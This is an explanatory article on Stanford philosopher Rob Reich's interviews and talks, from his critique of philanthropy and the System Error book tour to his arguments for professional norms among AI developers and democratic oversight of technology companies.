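# Rob Reich's interviews and podcast appearances on AI, tech power and democracy

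## Who Rob Reich is and how a critic of philanthropy came to speak about technology

Rob Reich is an American political philosopher at Stanford University who writes about private power in democratic societies. For many years he wrote about the power of wealthy donors, and more recently he has written about that of technology companies and AI developers. In 2021 he and two Stanford colleagues published *System Error*, a book about the technology industry. Since then he has repeatedly argued in podcasts, interviews and recorded talks that decisions about powerful technology belong to democratic institutions and not to companies alone.

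In a CV last revised in January 2026, Reich (2026) lists a philosophy degree from Yale, two years as a sixth-grade teacher in Houston, and a Stanford doctorate in education and master's in philosophy, both from 1998. He has taught political science at Stanford ever since, and in 2023 he took a chair in the social ethics of science and technology. He was an associate director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) from 2018 to 2023 and returned to that role in 2026. In between, he spent most of a year at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce set up after November 2023 to test the most capable AI models. He also co-directed Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society from 2008 to 2025. Stanford HAI's profile page, *Rob Reich*, still lists the co-directorship as current, so the CV is the safer guide to dates.

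Rob Reich is often confused with Robert Reich, the former US Secretary of Labor who teaches at Berkeley. The two are unrelated, but Rob is also short for Robert, and both men write about inequality and the rich. The former secretary endorsed the Stanford philosopher's book on philanthropy, in a blurb on the Princeton University Press page that begins "Rob Reich (no relation)". Philanthropy Daily credited a 2013 essay by the Stanford Reich to "Robert Reich", and the page for a podcast about *System Error*, FOMO Sapiens' *Can Entrepreneurial Thinking Save Big Tech?*, uses both names for him. Reich (2025) said "No cutesy econ videos for me" to distinguish himself from the former secretary before starting *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

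### The argument of *Just Giving*

Reich's work on philanthropy grew out of a puzzle about public schools in Palo Alto. Donations to them qualified for the charitable tax deduction, he recalled in Worth's *is philanthropy undemocratic*, so the federal government was helping to pay for gifts from parents in a wealthy suburb to their own children's schools. After about a decade of research, he published *Just Giving: Why Philanthropy Is Failing Democracy and How It Can Do Better* in 2018. His later case about technology has the same form as the book's argument.

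A large gift directs private assets to a public purpose that the donor has chosen, and Reich considers this an exercise of power whatever the donor's motives. In an interview that autumn, Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy* (2018), he used the example of Michael Bloomberg's $1.8 billion gift to Johns Hopkins University, made so that it could admit students without regard to their means. Reich thought the cause was excellent. But Bloomberg had said he wanted the same for all of higher education, and that would require a change in public policy, which no donor can make.

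Reich argues that the money donors give away is partly other people's, in answer to the objection that people may do what they like with their own. In an article version of the book for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he put the federal revenue forgone through charitable subsidies in 2016 at more than $50 billion. The deduction lowers a donor's tax bill by the amount of the gift multiplied by their top tax rate. In his example, Annie earns the median income of about $31,000 and falls in the 15 percent bracket, so a $1,000 gift to a food bank costs her $850. Bill earns $300,000 and pays a top rate of 39 percent, so the same gift costs him $610. The state therefore gives the richer donor more help for the same gift. In practice Annie would probably get no subsidy at all, since only taxpayers who itemise their deductions receive it, and about 90 percent do not. As a result, public money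 follows the preferences of the wealthy, who favour different causes from everyone else.

Reich also argues that foundations lack accountability. A company that sells things nobody wants goes out of business, and an official whose policies voters dislike can lose the next election. Foundations have no customers or voters, only grant applicants, who have every reason not to criticize them. Fewer than a tenth of foundations have a website, and by default foundations last forever. "There's no way to unelect Bill and Melinda Gates," Reich says. Ending the tax break would not solve the problem, since the very rich would still have more influence than anyone else because they have more to give. He concludes that citizens should scrutinize big donors before thanking them.

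Despite his criticism of foundations, Reich wants to keep them. He gave two reasons in a 2013 essay for *Boston Review*, which Marginal Revolution excerpted in *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). Foundations can fund public goods that a government majority would neglect (the "pluralism" argument), and they can run long, risky experiments in social policy that firms and elected officials have little incentive to attempt (the "discovery" argument). His model is Carnegie's libraries. Carnegie paid for the buildings on condition that towns put up matching money, usually 10 percent a year, and citizens later demanded that their towns take over the full cost. Reich likened the private experiment to an audition for public adoption. To encourage this kind of philanthropy, he proposed replacing the charitable tax deduction with a capped credit, equal for every donor.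 He also proposed a minimum size for foundations, a lifespan of perhaps 100 years and some form of peer review.

Reich did not always focus on power. The historian Stanley Katz recalled that when they first met, Reich thought relieving poverty was the only justifiable aim of charity. In *Rob Reich Responds*, a reply to Katz and two other reviewers, Reich (2018) said that he was still committed to equality but had changed his mind about where it applies. He now cared less about where the money goes and more about whether each citizen has an equal voice in deciding. This made his argument relevant beyond philanthropy, because one can ask who gets a say in any institution that shapes public life, including a social network, where a test of whether gifts reach the poor would be of little use.

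### Objections from both sides

Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, disputed Reich's premise about accountability in the *Boston Review* forum on the 2013 essay. His response, *Money, Power, and Constraint*, compared foundations with federal judges, who are also unelected but care about their reputations and worry about a backlash from the legislature. He argued that foundations are more exposed than courts because no doctrine protects them from an irritated Congress. He also thought Reich had picked the wrong target, and that the problem, if there is one, is wealth. Rich individuals can spend money on politics without disclosing it or facing the lobbying limits that bind foundations, and the tax code favours accumulated wealth in many other ways.

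In his Boston Review reply, *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich granted that reputation can hold a foundation to account but denied that this is a good thing, because a foundation that protects its reputation will avoid failure and seek approval, which defeats the purpose of experiment. The point is fair but awkward for him, because if foundations do their best work when free from public opinion, their lack of accountability cannot be simply a fault. His position is consistent only if society tolerates unaccountable power in exchange for discoveries, and Reich admitted that he did not know whether foundations were producing them. He did not directly answer Kramer on wealth. The later article comes closer to Kramer's view by conceding that the rich would still have power if they lost every tax advantage.

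Other critics thought him too lenient. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings accepted both values but wanted to spread the work of pursuing them more widely, for instance through public grants awarded by juries of citizens. Reich replied that federal agencies already make such grants and that politicians interfere, citing a recent Senate vote to defund nearly all political science research supported by the National Science Foundation. So even in 2013 he did not think everything of public value should be accountable to elected politicians.

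The blogger Scott Alexander made a blunter challenge in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). He quoted Reich's complaint that "there's no way to vote out the Gateses" and contrasted it with approval ratings of 76 percent for Bill Gates and 19 percent for Congress. He asked why it is democratic to move money from people the public trusts to a body it despises. Popularity doesn't make Gates accountable, because an admirer who changes her mind still can't vote him out. But Alexander's question does show how much Reich's argument depends on elected institutions working tolerably well, and his argument about technology depends on this even more.

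### From donors to technology companies

An episode of Tiny Spark, a *Nonprofit Quarterly* podcast, records Reich's move from philanthropy to technology. The 38-minute episode, *Stanford Professors Take On Silicon Valley*, was released on 7 October 2021. The host, Amy Costello, had interviewed Reich about philanthropy before, and opened with a clip from 2018. In the clip, Reich says that wherever there is concentrated power in a democracy, "the civic attitude toward it should be scrutiny, not gratitude." He allows that gratitude may follow if the donor's power turns out to support democracy. Costello then told listeners that Reich was now taking on Big Tech, meaning the few very large technology companies, such as Facebook and Google, whose products shape public life.

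Reich appeared with his co-authors, the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein. Reich compared Silicon Valley to someone in his late teens who has discovered his own strength before his judgement has caught up, and who needs other adults to install guardrails. "Democracy is that guardrail," he said, adding that he and his co-authors welcome private innovation. When Costello asked how a government could keep pace, Weinstein said he wanted more technical expertise inside government, so that politicians need not rely on company lobbyists, and early trials of new technologies by states and cities. He also wanted technologists to develop an ethic of responsibility like the one doctors built up over generations, because officials will not always see what is coming.

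Near the end, Costello asked Reich what donors and technologists have in common, and Reich described a "through-line". *Just Giving* had asked whether wealthy people who solve problems on society's behalf displace what citizens ought to do together. Reich said technology companies raise a similar worry because they wield great power over public life and pay no attention to its civic side effects. His example was the newsfeed, which people now use for news and politics as well as entertainment. In both cases, he objected to the habit of leaving decisions to someone else, whether a philanthropist or an expert technologist.

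The parallel holds only in part because, by Reich's own account, a company has customers and competitors and can fail, and the lack of these constraints is what made foundations so odd. A defender of Facebook could say that anyone who dislikes it may leave. Reich's remarks on civic side effects partly answer this, because a customer who leaves does not repair the public debate that everyone else still depends on. Sahami supplied the rest of the answer in the same episode with an analogy to roads. Societies set speed limits, put up traffic lights and expect drivers to take care, rather than simply telling people who worry about traffic deaths to stop driving. The case against technology companies thus depends less on a lack of accountability than on their being accountable to buyers and investors when the effects fall on citizens.

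### The course behind the book

At FAR.AI in March 2025, Reich described a more practical route to the subject, which began with his students. In the early 2010s, undergraduates were leaving the social sciences, and to some degree the humanities, to major in computer science in record numbers. He did not object to the choice, but it bothered him that they made it so early and combined it with so little else. Students arrived at 17 or 18 already decided and got onto what he called a conveyor belt, which took them to a start-up or a big technology company a few years later with little thought about policy or governance along the way.

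Few of those students were likely to come across new courses in his own department, so Reich approached Sahami, whom he called the most popular professor at Stanford and who taught its largest class, the introduction to computer science. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein built a course on ethics, policy and technological change, which the CV dates to 2018. The course led to *System Error*, and then to online classes for people already working in the industry. Reich turned increasingly to AI safety and to what he calls AI governance, meaning government law and regulation together with the professional norms of AI developers. That work led him to the US AI Safety Institute.

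Reich's CV suggests that the break with his earlier work was less clean than this. In 2013 he was already writing papers on "digital civil society" with Lucy Bernholz, a philanthropy colleague. He was also closer to donors than a reader of *Just Giving* might expect. He co-founded GivingTuesday, an annual campaign for charitable giving, and sat on the board of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, from 2013 to 2018. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, later grew out of GiveWell. In 2018 his title at the philanthropy centre included the names of Laura Andreessen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

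### Transcripts, recordings and summaries

Records of what Reich has said vary in reliability. The Tiny Spark episode and the FAR.AI talk have full transcripts, which let readers tell Reich's words from those of his co-authors and the host. However, the FAR.AI transcript has an audio gap in the middle of one of Reich's answers, and it often prints "AC" where he evidently said AISI (AI Safety Institute). Written interviews, such as the one with Stanford News or the telephone conversation that Carver printed as questions and answers in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, are reliable on substance, though editors usually tidy such texts.

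Other appearances, including the FOMO Sapiens episode and Singularity University's *The Failures of Big Tech & How to Fix It*, are available as audio with a few lines of description. Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021) is an editorial summary of Reich's joint event with Sahami and Weinstein in September 2021. Descriptions and summaries are good evidence of who took part and what they discussed, but their wording was chosen by producers and editors, who want people to listen. For example, on the page for Pretrained, a podcast by two Stanford graduates, the hosts write that Reich "skewers" Silicon Valley and "indicts" Stanford.

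The blurb for the Tiny Spark episode differs from the transcript. In the blurb, the producers credit all three authors with wanting technology to serve the public interest "above shareholder's interests". The nearest passage in the transcript comes from Weinstein, who was talking about bringing technologists into government to work for the public interest "and not only shareholder interests". A writer who attributed the blurb's words to Reich would be quoting the wrong speaker and making a stronger claim than anyone made in the episode.

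## The System Error book tour, 2021 and 2022

*System Error* came out on 7 September 2021, and Reich, Sahami and Weinstein promoted it for about six months, often together. The *Media* page on the book's website lists 21 events, from a talk at the Computer History Museum on 8 September to the South by Southwest festival the following March, in addition to radio, television and podcast appearances. Reich spoke alone in Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), an interview published on 10 September that covers his argument from the training of engineers to the remedies. He made the same case elsewhere in much the same words.

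### From a method to an outlook

In Unfinished's *The internet needs new systems that aren’t only centered around efficiency*, the transcript of a conference session that September, Reich recalled thinking he would have to master machine learning before he could write about the power of technology companies. He decided that citizens needed to understand the mindset of technologists, which he called one of "incessant optimization", although they could do without mastering machine learning.

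To optimize is to make a chosen number as large or as small as possible. Farrell and Weyl (2021), reviewing the book for *Boston Review* in *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?*, divide the method into four steps. The engineer first picks the quantity to maximize or minimize, which gives an "objective function" that ranks possible solutions from best to worst. The engineer then identifies the available resources and limits, searches for the best solution within them, and revises as more data arrive. Computer science students learn to think this way early. Reich did not object to the method in its place, but he pointed out that it is only a means, so pursuing a bad goal efficiently makes the world worse.

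Most of what people care about is hard to measure, so engineers pick a stand-in, and the trouble starts with that choice. Reich told Stanford HAI that Facebook set out to connect people but judged its success mainly by how many were on the platform, a poor measure of human connection. In an extract from the book in Time, he and his co-authors supported this with a 2016 memo by a Facebook vice president, Andrew Bosworth, who wrote that anything that lets the company connect more people more often is "*de facto* good". At the Unfinished session Reich named a different stand-in, engagement on the platform. A count of users doesn't show whether they are any closer to one another, and maximizing engagement gives a company a reason to promote whatever holds attention, including lies and quarrels.

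It is harder to tell how much of this comes from engineers' training and how much from the need to make money. In NPR's *New Book Answers The Questions* (2021), Sahami said that executives keep optimizing the same metrics after they learn of the harm, because the metrics bring in revenue. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who once led Google's advertising business, said onstage with Reich at the Unfinished session that no individual decision at Google had been wrong, but that a company that wanted to keep growing gave advertisements more and more space, and after ten years they dominated the platform. That could happen without anyone at Google having a peculiar outlook. Weinstein allowed for this in The Browser's *System Error*, a joint interview, by blaming the technologists' mindset, a system of finance that rewards scale, and politicians' deliberate indifference. Reich usually led with the mindset, which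 better explains why Facebook's staff could believe that growth was good for everyone than why the company wanted growth.

Reich then argued that optimization turns from a method into an outlook on life. He said a Stanford colleague tells students that everything in life is an optimization problem. Reich and his co-authors' favourite example was Soylent, a meal-replacement powder that a software engineer devised in 2013 because he found shopping, cooking and cleaning up inefficient. Anyone can ignore Soylent, but they worried about products built in the same spirit that become too widespread to avoid.

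Applied to politics, this outlook makes democracy seem slow and its results poor. Reich said that Silicon Valley's founders tend to be libertarians and the programmers who work for them tend to be optimizers, and that together they optimize for as little government as possible. He described a dinner where prominent technologists discussed creating a new state devoted to scientific and technological progress. Someone proposed using Google's hiring test as the test for citizenship. Reich asked whether the state would be a democracy, and almost everyone said no, because democracy holds back progress. He told the audience that this story was not in the book, but the Time extract from its first chapter includes it, without the hiring test. He never named the guests, and people who accept an invitation to design such a state are unlikely to be typical engineers.

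### Democracy as a referee

Reich answered that these engineers judge democracy by the wrong standard. Optimizing requires a goal from the start, but citizens disagree about goals. He told Stanford HAI that democracy is "essentially a technological design for fairly refereeing and resolving the disagreements" among citizens. He told The Browser that people may reasonably expect democracy to provide guardrails against the worst outcomes, an equal voice for everyone, and rules that citizens can keep updating.

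He said almost the same thing in unSILOed Podcast's *Computer Science is Not A Value Neutral Enterprise*, where he called democracy "a fair process for refereeing, contesting preferences and values amongst citizens" who live together. He did not mention resolving anything there, so democracy sounds more like an ongoing contest than a way to settle disagreements. The excerpt also contains the sentence "We need a social system, a political system that optimizes." Reich was paraphrasing the engineer's opinion, but the producers printed it without marking the change of voice.

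On this argument, slowness alone is no reason to replace democracy. The argument doesn't show that American institutions referee fairly, though, and Reich called them "very dysfunctional" in the same Browser interview. Reich and his co-authors also defended democracy by its results. Tweed (2021), in *Will the Facebook Papers be the Catalyst for the Big Tech Reboot?*, quotes them as writing that democracies have generally excelled at avoiding mass starvation and nuclear war and at eliminating extreme poverty. A technocrat could dispute that claim with evidence such as China's record on poverty. The defences based on fairness and on results are compatible only if people who disagree about the best outcome can still agree on the worst ones.

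### Values in products, and the "unelected governor"

Reich's second main claim was that engineers build values into what they make. His clearest example was end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Neither the company nor the police can read it, so the designers have put privacy ahead of national security and personal safety, though they could have chosen otherwise. Apple had recently announced that it would scan photos uploaded to iCloud for images of child abuse. Reich said this was presumably because its leaders cared about children's safety.

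Social media companies face a similar trade-off between free expression and protection from hate speech and misinformation. It is messier than the one in encryption because a legislature could decide by law whether the police may have access to messages, while moderating a social network requires constant judgements about particular posts.

Reich objected that people inside companies were making all these choices. He told Stanford HAI that Mark Zuckerberg was the "unelected governor — dictator, even" of the speech environment for more than three billion people. He had similarly complained that nobody can unelect Bill and Melinda Gates. On NPR nine days later, he put the number of people under Zuckerberg's control at "nearly 4 billion". The Wall Street Journal had just reported, based on internal documents, that Facebook knew its products did harm. Reich asked whether the company was like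 Big Tobacco, with capable staff who tinker with a product that is "just basically broken".

Reich objected more to Zuckerberg's position than to his character, telling The Browser that whether Zuckerberg is a good or a bad person is "at best a secondary issue". Sahami, relaying Reich's argument in College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, added that even if Zuckerberg were an expert on free speech, Americans do not let one person decide who may speak.

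It is less clear who should decide instead. *Reboot Required*, the Washington Free Beacon's review, objected that the American government may not police speech either, outside strict bounds, and criticized *System Error* for proposing anti-trolling laws and limits on the spread of posts that fail a fact-check. In the Stanford HAI interview, Reich called for democratic institutions to help make "value tradeoffs", but none of the remedies he then listed would set rules for speech. The closest was antitrust law, which might reduce Zuckerberg's power over speech.

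### "Delete Facebook" and the remedies

At the Computer History Museum, an audience member asked whether the public had already decided by freely choosing to use these products. Reich replied that private governance needs scrutiny once one man controls the information on a platform with over three billion users, and that consumers cannot fix problems of that size by individual choice. He said to Stanford HAI that telling people to "delete Facebook" is like telling drivers who complain about potholes to stop driving, when they want better roads. Sahami also made this comparison on Tiny Spark. At the Unfinished session, Reich made the same point using California's wildfires, saying that clearing the brush around one's house is wise but will not prevent the next fire season.

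The comparison is a good argument for having collective rules. It helps less in choosing them, because nearly all drivers want fewer crashes, while people who want Facebook to change often want opposite changes.

Reich told Stanford HAI about five remedies:

- Antitrust actions would check the concentrated power of the largest companies.
- Independent people would carry out algorithmic audits, inspecting decisions made by software for unfairness or discrimination, above all in public institutions.
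- A federal privacy law would give all Americans protections like those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act.
- Changes to the tax code would reward companies for hiring and keeping workers, where existing incentives favour buying machines to replace them.
- Every employee would share responsibility for ethics. Reich thought it a mistake to appoint a chief ethics officer, because the rest of the company could then treat ethics as someone else's job.

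When the museum audience asked whether the government should break up Big Tech, Sahami said no. He argued that several smaller Facebooks would be less able to deal with misinformation, and that there would be more of it. He preferred antitrust scrutiny that changes a company's behaviour, as he thought the suit against Microsoft had done.

The authors based their case for audits mainly on an episode at Amazon, which Sahami described on NPR. The company built software to screen job applicants' résumés, and a team that checked it found it was biased against women. Engineers could not remove all the bias, so Amazon scrapped the system. Sahami asked what goes unnoticed elsewhere if such a sophisticated company could not fix its own software. On the tour, the authors mostly discussed this sort of AI, which helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. According to Tweed, they also warned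 in the book that OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 might make it possible to flood the internet with machine-written content.

Reich told the museum audience that a compulsory ethics course for computer science students would not be enough and that universities should teach ethics throughout the degree. He said on unSILOed that no university course will cure the human temptation to cut corners, and that he was more interested in revealing the values people already follow without noticing.

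### What hosts and reviewers asked

The hosts of Uncertain Things' *Big Tech VS Democracy* asked whether politicians can be trusted to regulate technology. In *After the Disruption* (2021), his Wall Street Journal review of the book, Frank Rose also judged most politicians out of their depth on the subject. Weinstein, who had served in the Obama administration, answered this concern most fully. He told the museum audience that the system was "failing by choice" because the federal government had let its technical expertise decay. He also told the College Board that the most important decisions are about competing values, and that people don't need to be technologists to weigh them. That is true, but legislators who know which value to favour still have to write rules that work.

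The authors also worried that government responds too slowly to new technology. Two days before the book came out, they published an essay in The Atlantic called "Democracy Is Losing Its Race With Disruption". When Weinstein spoke at the museum, he traced that race back to the telegraph and telephone. In his account, private firms innovate, one of them comes to dominate and uses its wealth to influence politics, and the government regulates late, with rules that do not adjust as the technology changes. Reform then depends on a policy window, a limited period in which political conditions make new laws possible, and Weinstein thought one had opened.

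Tweed describes two of the book's proposals for keeping up with technology. Congress would revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technology until it lost its funding in the 1990s. Governments would also set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company may deploy a new product provisionally while officials spend a year writing rules for it and then assess the results. Reich later argued that regulation should lag somewhat behind technology, a view more consistent with the sandboxes than with talk of losing a race.

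The Uncertain Things hosts also asked whether anyone cares about privacy. On NPR, Lulu Garcia-Navarro asked why Americans object so loudly to government surveillance and so little to corporate surveillance. Weinstein answered that American law protects health and educational records but had made no similar effort for data gathered online, and that public concern had reached "such a fever pitch" that Europe and California were acting. New laws are better evidence of what legislators want than of what users want. Sahami came closer to answering the question when he told the College Board that users can either accept a company's terms of service or go without the product. People who click "agree" may therefore dislike the terms but see no way to improve them.

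Weinstein told the museum audience that people who say America must let Big Tech do as it likes or lose to China are using competition as an excuse to dodge responsibility. He said the United States should work with allies who value justice, equality and privacy. Reich made a similar argument to The Browser. He said that America innovates and Europe regulates, so democracies compete with one another while China fuses the regime with the technology, and he thought democracies would do better to cooperate. Neither addressed the harder question of what to do if rules that are good for citizens also slow American companies down.

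The Washington Free Beacon reviewer applied the book's main idea to regulators, arguing that they can optimize mindlessly too. The reviewer's example was Lorena Gonzalez, a California assemblywoman who pushed to reclassify Uber and Lyft drivers despite an outcry from many gig workers. The reviewer thought the authors wanted rule by experts as much as Silicon Valley did, only with different experts. Reich could reply that voters can remove a legislator but not Zuckerberg. But the reviewer was right that optimization isn't unique to technology companies. In *The Cult of Optimization*, a later essay in The Ideas Letter that draws on the book, Phil Tinline traces the modern method to military logistics and to George Dantzig, a mathematician who was working on plans for the US Air Force in 1947. Tinline thinks governments could use optimization for public ends if they set firm constraints, such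 as limits on inequality.

Most reviewers preferred the book's account of the problems to its proposed solutions. In her New York Times review, *What went wrong with Big Tech*, Swisher (2021) complained of "only one short chapter about solutions", and Rose found most of the fixes "so high-minded and general" that he wondered whether they would work. Reich had offered a reasonable defence against the charge of vagueness when he told The Browser that the book was not a policy blueprint and that he expected ongoing challenges that no single reform would settle.

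Farrell and Weyl thought the book explained better than anyone else had how Silicon Valley went wrong, but they raised an objection that more detail would not have met. The book opens with the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and its remedies depend on the political system that had just come so close to failing. Under those conditions, they wrote, the large reforms would be "practically impossible to implement". They contrasted this with Taiwan, whose government became a model of digital democracy only after protesters occupied the legislature for 24 days in 2014 and forced concessions. The reviewer in Reboot's *system error*, a newsletter for young technologists, agreed with the book's policies but thought it underestimated the companies. When Australia proposed new regulation in 2021, Google threatened to shut down its search engine there, Facebook removed Australian news pages,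 and the government ended up with a weaker law.

On NPR, Garcia-Navarro asked Reich whether left and right could agree on what to regulate, given their different concerns. He said that a long era of "principled regulatory indifference" was ending, which implied that regulation would come but left open whether the parties could agree on any. His co-authors were more practical and suggested starting with the easiest issues. Weinstein told the museum audience that progress on privacy, high-stakes algorithms and the effects of AI on jobs would prove that government could rein in Big Tech. Sahami told the College Board that some of this, including privacy, was "pretty low-hanging fruit" and that success there would show democracy could handle the bigger issues. Congress passed no comprehensive privacy law in 2021 or 2022, which supported Farrell and Weyl's argument even on an issue that Reich's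 co-authors had considered easy.

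## Generative AI and the missing norms of AI developers, 2022 and 2023

Reich was working on large AI models before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2021 he was one of many authors of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford paper listed in his CV. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Percy Liang, a co-author, later recalled two of the paper's themes in *Generative AI* (2023), a collection of short essays from Stanford HAI by Li, Altman and colleagues. The first was that models trained on more data had gained abilities that earlier ones lacked, which both excited and worried researchers. The second was that developers were building many products on the same few models, so any improvement or flaw in a model would spread to everything built on it. Because the paper had so many authors,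 neither point can be credited to Reich in particular.

Reich himself was concerned that year about who would do the research. The economist Daron Acemoglu had argued that AI was automating too much work while developers neglected human productivity, according to MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken*. In "Why AI Needs Academia", part of Boston Review's forum *Redesigning AI*, Reich replied that the frontier of AI science should be in universities. According to Stanford HAI's summary, he objected to leaving critical questions to scientists who answer to corporate leaders.

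Research moved further into industry instead. Klyman, Bao and colleagues wrote in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) that no university could build a model to match industry's frontier models, the most capable at the time. Companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (March 2026), Schneier cited a report that Meta had offered a single researcher $250 million over four years.

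If companies lead AI research, their critics have to influence the people who work there. By spring 2022, Reich hoped to do this through professional norms, the standards that members of a profession hold one another to even when the law doesn't require them.

### A code of conduct for AI developers

Reich's May talk *Silicon vs Carbon* (2022) was subtitled "Professional Ethics". He had spoken on the same theme at a Stanford conference that spring, and he explained it in a June interview with Stanford HAI. He said that AI is a young field. Computer science dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and people with degrees in it gained social power only in the 2000s, so it has had far less time than medicine or law to develop professional ethics. He had compared Silicon Valley to a teenager on Tiny Spark, and he now made the same comparison about AI science. It drew more attention when he repeated it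 to Esquire in May 2023. Futurism's *AI researchers are more like late-stage teenagers* and the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2023) both reported it and called him Robert Reich.

Comparing AI developers to teenagers is a little misleading, because teenagers mature by themselves. Reich acknowledged that professions often reform only after scandals, such as the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee experiments on Black men. He wanted AI developers to act before they had a scandal of their own.

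Reich pointed out that every hospital has an ethics committee and that biomedical researchers must submit their plans to an institutional review board. Someone who invents a drug in a garage can't try it on the neighbours without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but an AI developer could train a model, put it to use and share it with anyone. In established professions such as medicine and law, people can also lose their licence or the respect of colleagues for conduct that is not a crime. Reich asked people to imagine a model that predicts from a person's face whether they will commit a crime. He compared such work to phrenology and thought its developer would face no professional consequences.

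Reich's proposed code would require developers to study how a model might harm marginalized groups before releasing it. It would also discourage them from collecting personal data online without consent and limit facial recognition in public places. He thought prominent AI scientists had to speak out first. A code at a single company might earn it a "gold star", he argued, but society would be no better off if bad practice continued elsewhere. He offered Stanford HAI's Ethics and Society Review as a working example. Applicants for HAI grants must put their projects before a panel that includes anthropologists, historians, doctors and philosophers. The panel has influence because researchers must go through it to get funding, but a company that funds its own research has no such reason to listen.

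Reich was less clear about what government should do. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* reports that he told the spring conference that regulation was premature, because nobody had done the ethical thinking needed to know what the rules should be. Yet when Stanford HAI asked whether developers should have to audit their systems for bias and other dangers, he said "Of course." He also wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, to examine hiring software. The commission could do that under existing law, but a general duty to audit would probably need new legislation.

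### Students' essays

On 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT's release, The Guardian published "Now AI can write students' essays for them, will everyone become a cheat?" Stanford HAI lists the article under Reich's name. That December, Tech & Learning interviewed Reich, Sahami and Weinstein for "Free AI Writing Tools Can Write Essays in Minutes" and credited the Guardian article to all three. They had already used GPT-3 to write a small part of *System Error*.

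In the article they proposed that AI companies deposit all text from their commercial models in an independent repository, so that teachers could check essays against it for plagiarism. They also suggested age limits and systems to verify users' ages. They planned to add a warning to their own course's syllabus, although Weinstein admitted that they could not detect AI-written work and Reich called it "an honor system."

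Reich was right that detection would be hard. Practical Ethics' *It has become possible to use cutting edge AI language models to generate convincing high school and undergraduate essays* (2022) includes an essay by ChatGPT and a second text, also by ChatGPT, revealing that a machine had written the first. It describes both as indistinguishable from a competent undergraduate's work. The repository would have helped only with models whose makers took part, and by May 2023, unwire.hk reported, Reich was saying that people at Stanford could imitate ChatGPT for about $600. A student could also reword the text.

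Reich described the harm he feared most in "In Education, a 'Disaster in the Making'", his contribution to Stanford HAI's March 2023 collection. He argued that writing trains people to think, so students who let ChatGPT write their essays don't learn to think. Unlike a calculator, which spares people tedious work, ChatGPT does the work that an essay is supposed to make students practise. He did not have this worry about professionals, whose performance the same tools might improve.

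Reich overstated the connection between writing and thinking when he wrote that "Becoming a good writer is the same thing as becoming a good thinker," since some people who reason well in mathematics or conversation write badly. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that writing essays is one of the main ways students learn to work through an argument.

His prediction that students would hand their work to machines has held up well. Times Higher Education's *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI’s rise?* describes Einstein AI, a product advertised as able to log in to a student's courses, watch the lectures, write the papers and submit the homework. It is harder to say how much learning students lose as a result. To find out, researchers would have to take the tools away and compare how well students who had relied on them write and reason with how well others do.

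Reich expected this harm only "absent special design considerations". In the same collection, the computer scientist Peter Norvig suggested some designs that might help. Most children will never have a personal tutor, and Norvig hoped that language models could help teachers fill the gap and make education more equal. To reduce the risk of errors, he suggested that a model could ask Socratic questions without asserting anything, or that a teacher could vet its material first. A tutor that only asks questions would address much of Reich's concern, because students would still have to think for themselves, though students in a hurry may prefer a product that writes the answer.

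Reich blamed the spread of unrestricted writing tools on competition. He wrote that OpenAI had at first limited access to its models for fear of abuse, but that others did not adopt its precautions once the race to sell the technology began. He wanted companies to agree on a shared framework for releasing language models, and he told them to look at what biologists had done about gene editing.

### The gene-editing comparison

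Reich had told the gene-editing story since at least 2022, and he gave his fullest version at FAR.AI in March 2025. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for developing the gene-editing tool CRISPR, at first saw only its benefits. Then she had a nightmare in which Hitler told her he was very interested in her discovery. She held an emergency meeting with other leading researchers, and they published an article calling for a voluntary ban on using CRISPR on human embryos or human beings until society had discussed the limits.

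Years later He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher who had done postdoctoral work at Stanford, edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, to try to make them resistant to HIV. According to Reich, no conference would then let the researcher speak and no journal would publish him. Reich said he often asks people to name an AI developer who broke no law but violated a norm of the field and "suffered a professional cost for it", and that he had not yet received an answer.

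Reich places the nightmare a few months after the discovery and the article six months later, but Doudna and her colleagues published their method in 2012 and the call for restraint appeared in *Science* in 2015. That article strongly discouraged clinical use of edited embryos but left room for laboratory research, so it was narrower than the rule of "no experimentation on human embryos" that The Bulwark reports. He Jiankui spoke at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong days after news of the twins broke in November 2018, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally. Reich told FAR.AI that the government had imprisoned He Jiankui "for separate reasons", but the conviction was for the same experiment.

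Reich is right that scientists shut out He Jiankui, and that they had agreed on a limit clear enough that everyone could see he had crossed it. But they acted only after the twins were born, and the state imposed the heaviest penalty.

### Norms and competing companies

A participant at FAR.AI objected that no professional body oversees "some random person" who builds a hugely valuable AI start-up with no regard for safety. The participant also asked whether China and the West might develop rival standards. Reich answered only the question about standards, saying that scientists from both sides needed places to meet outside government.

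The objection is serious because academic biologists need journals, conferences and grants, all of which their peers control, while an AI company can get the investors, customers and computing power it needs without other researchers' approval.

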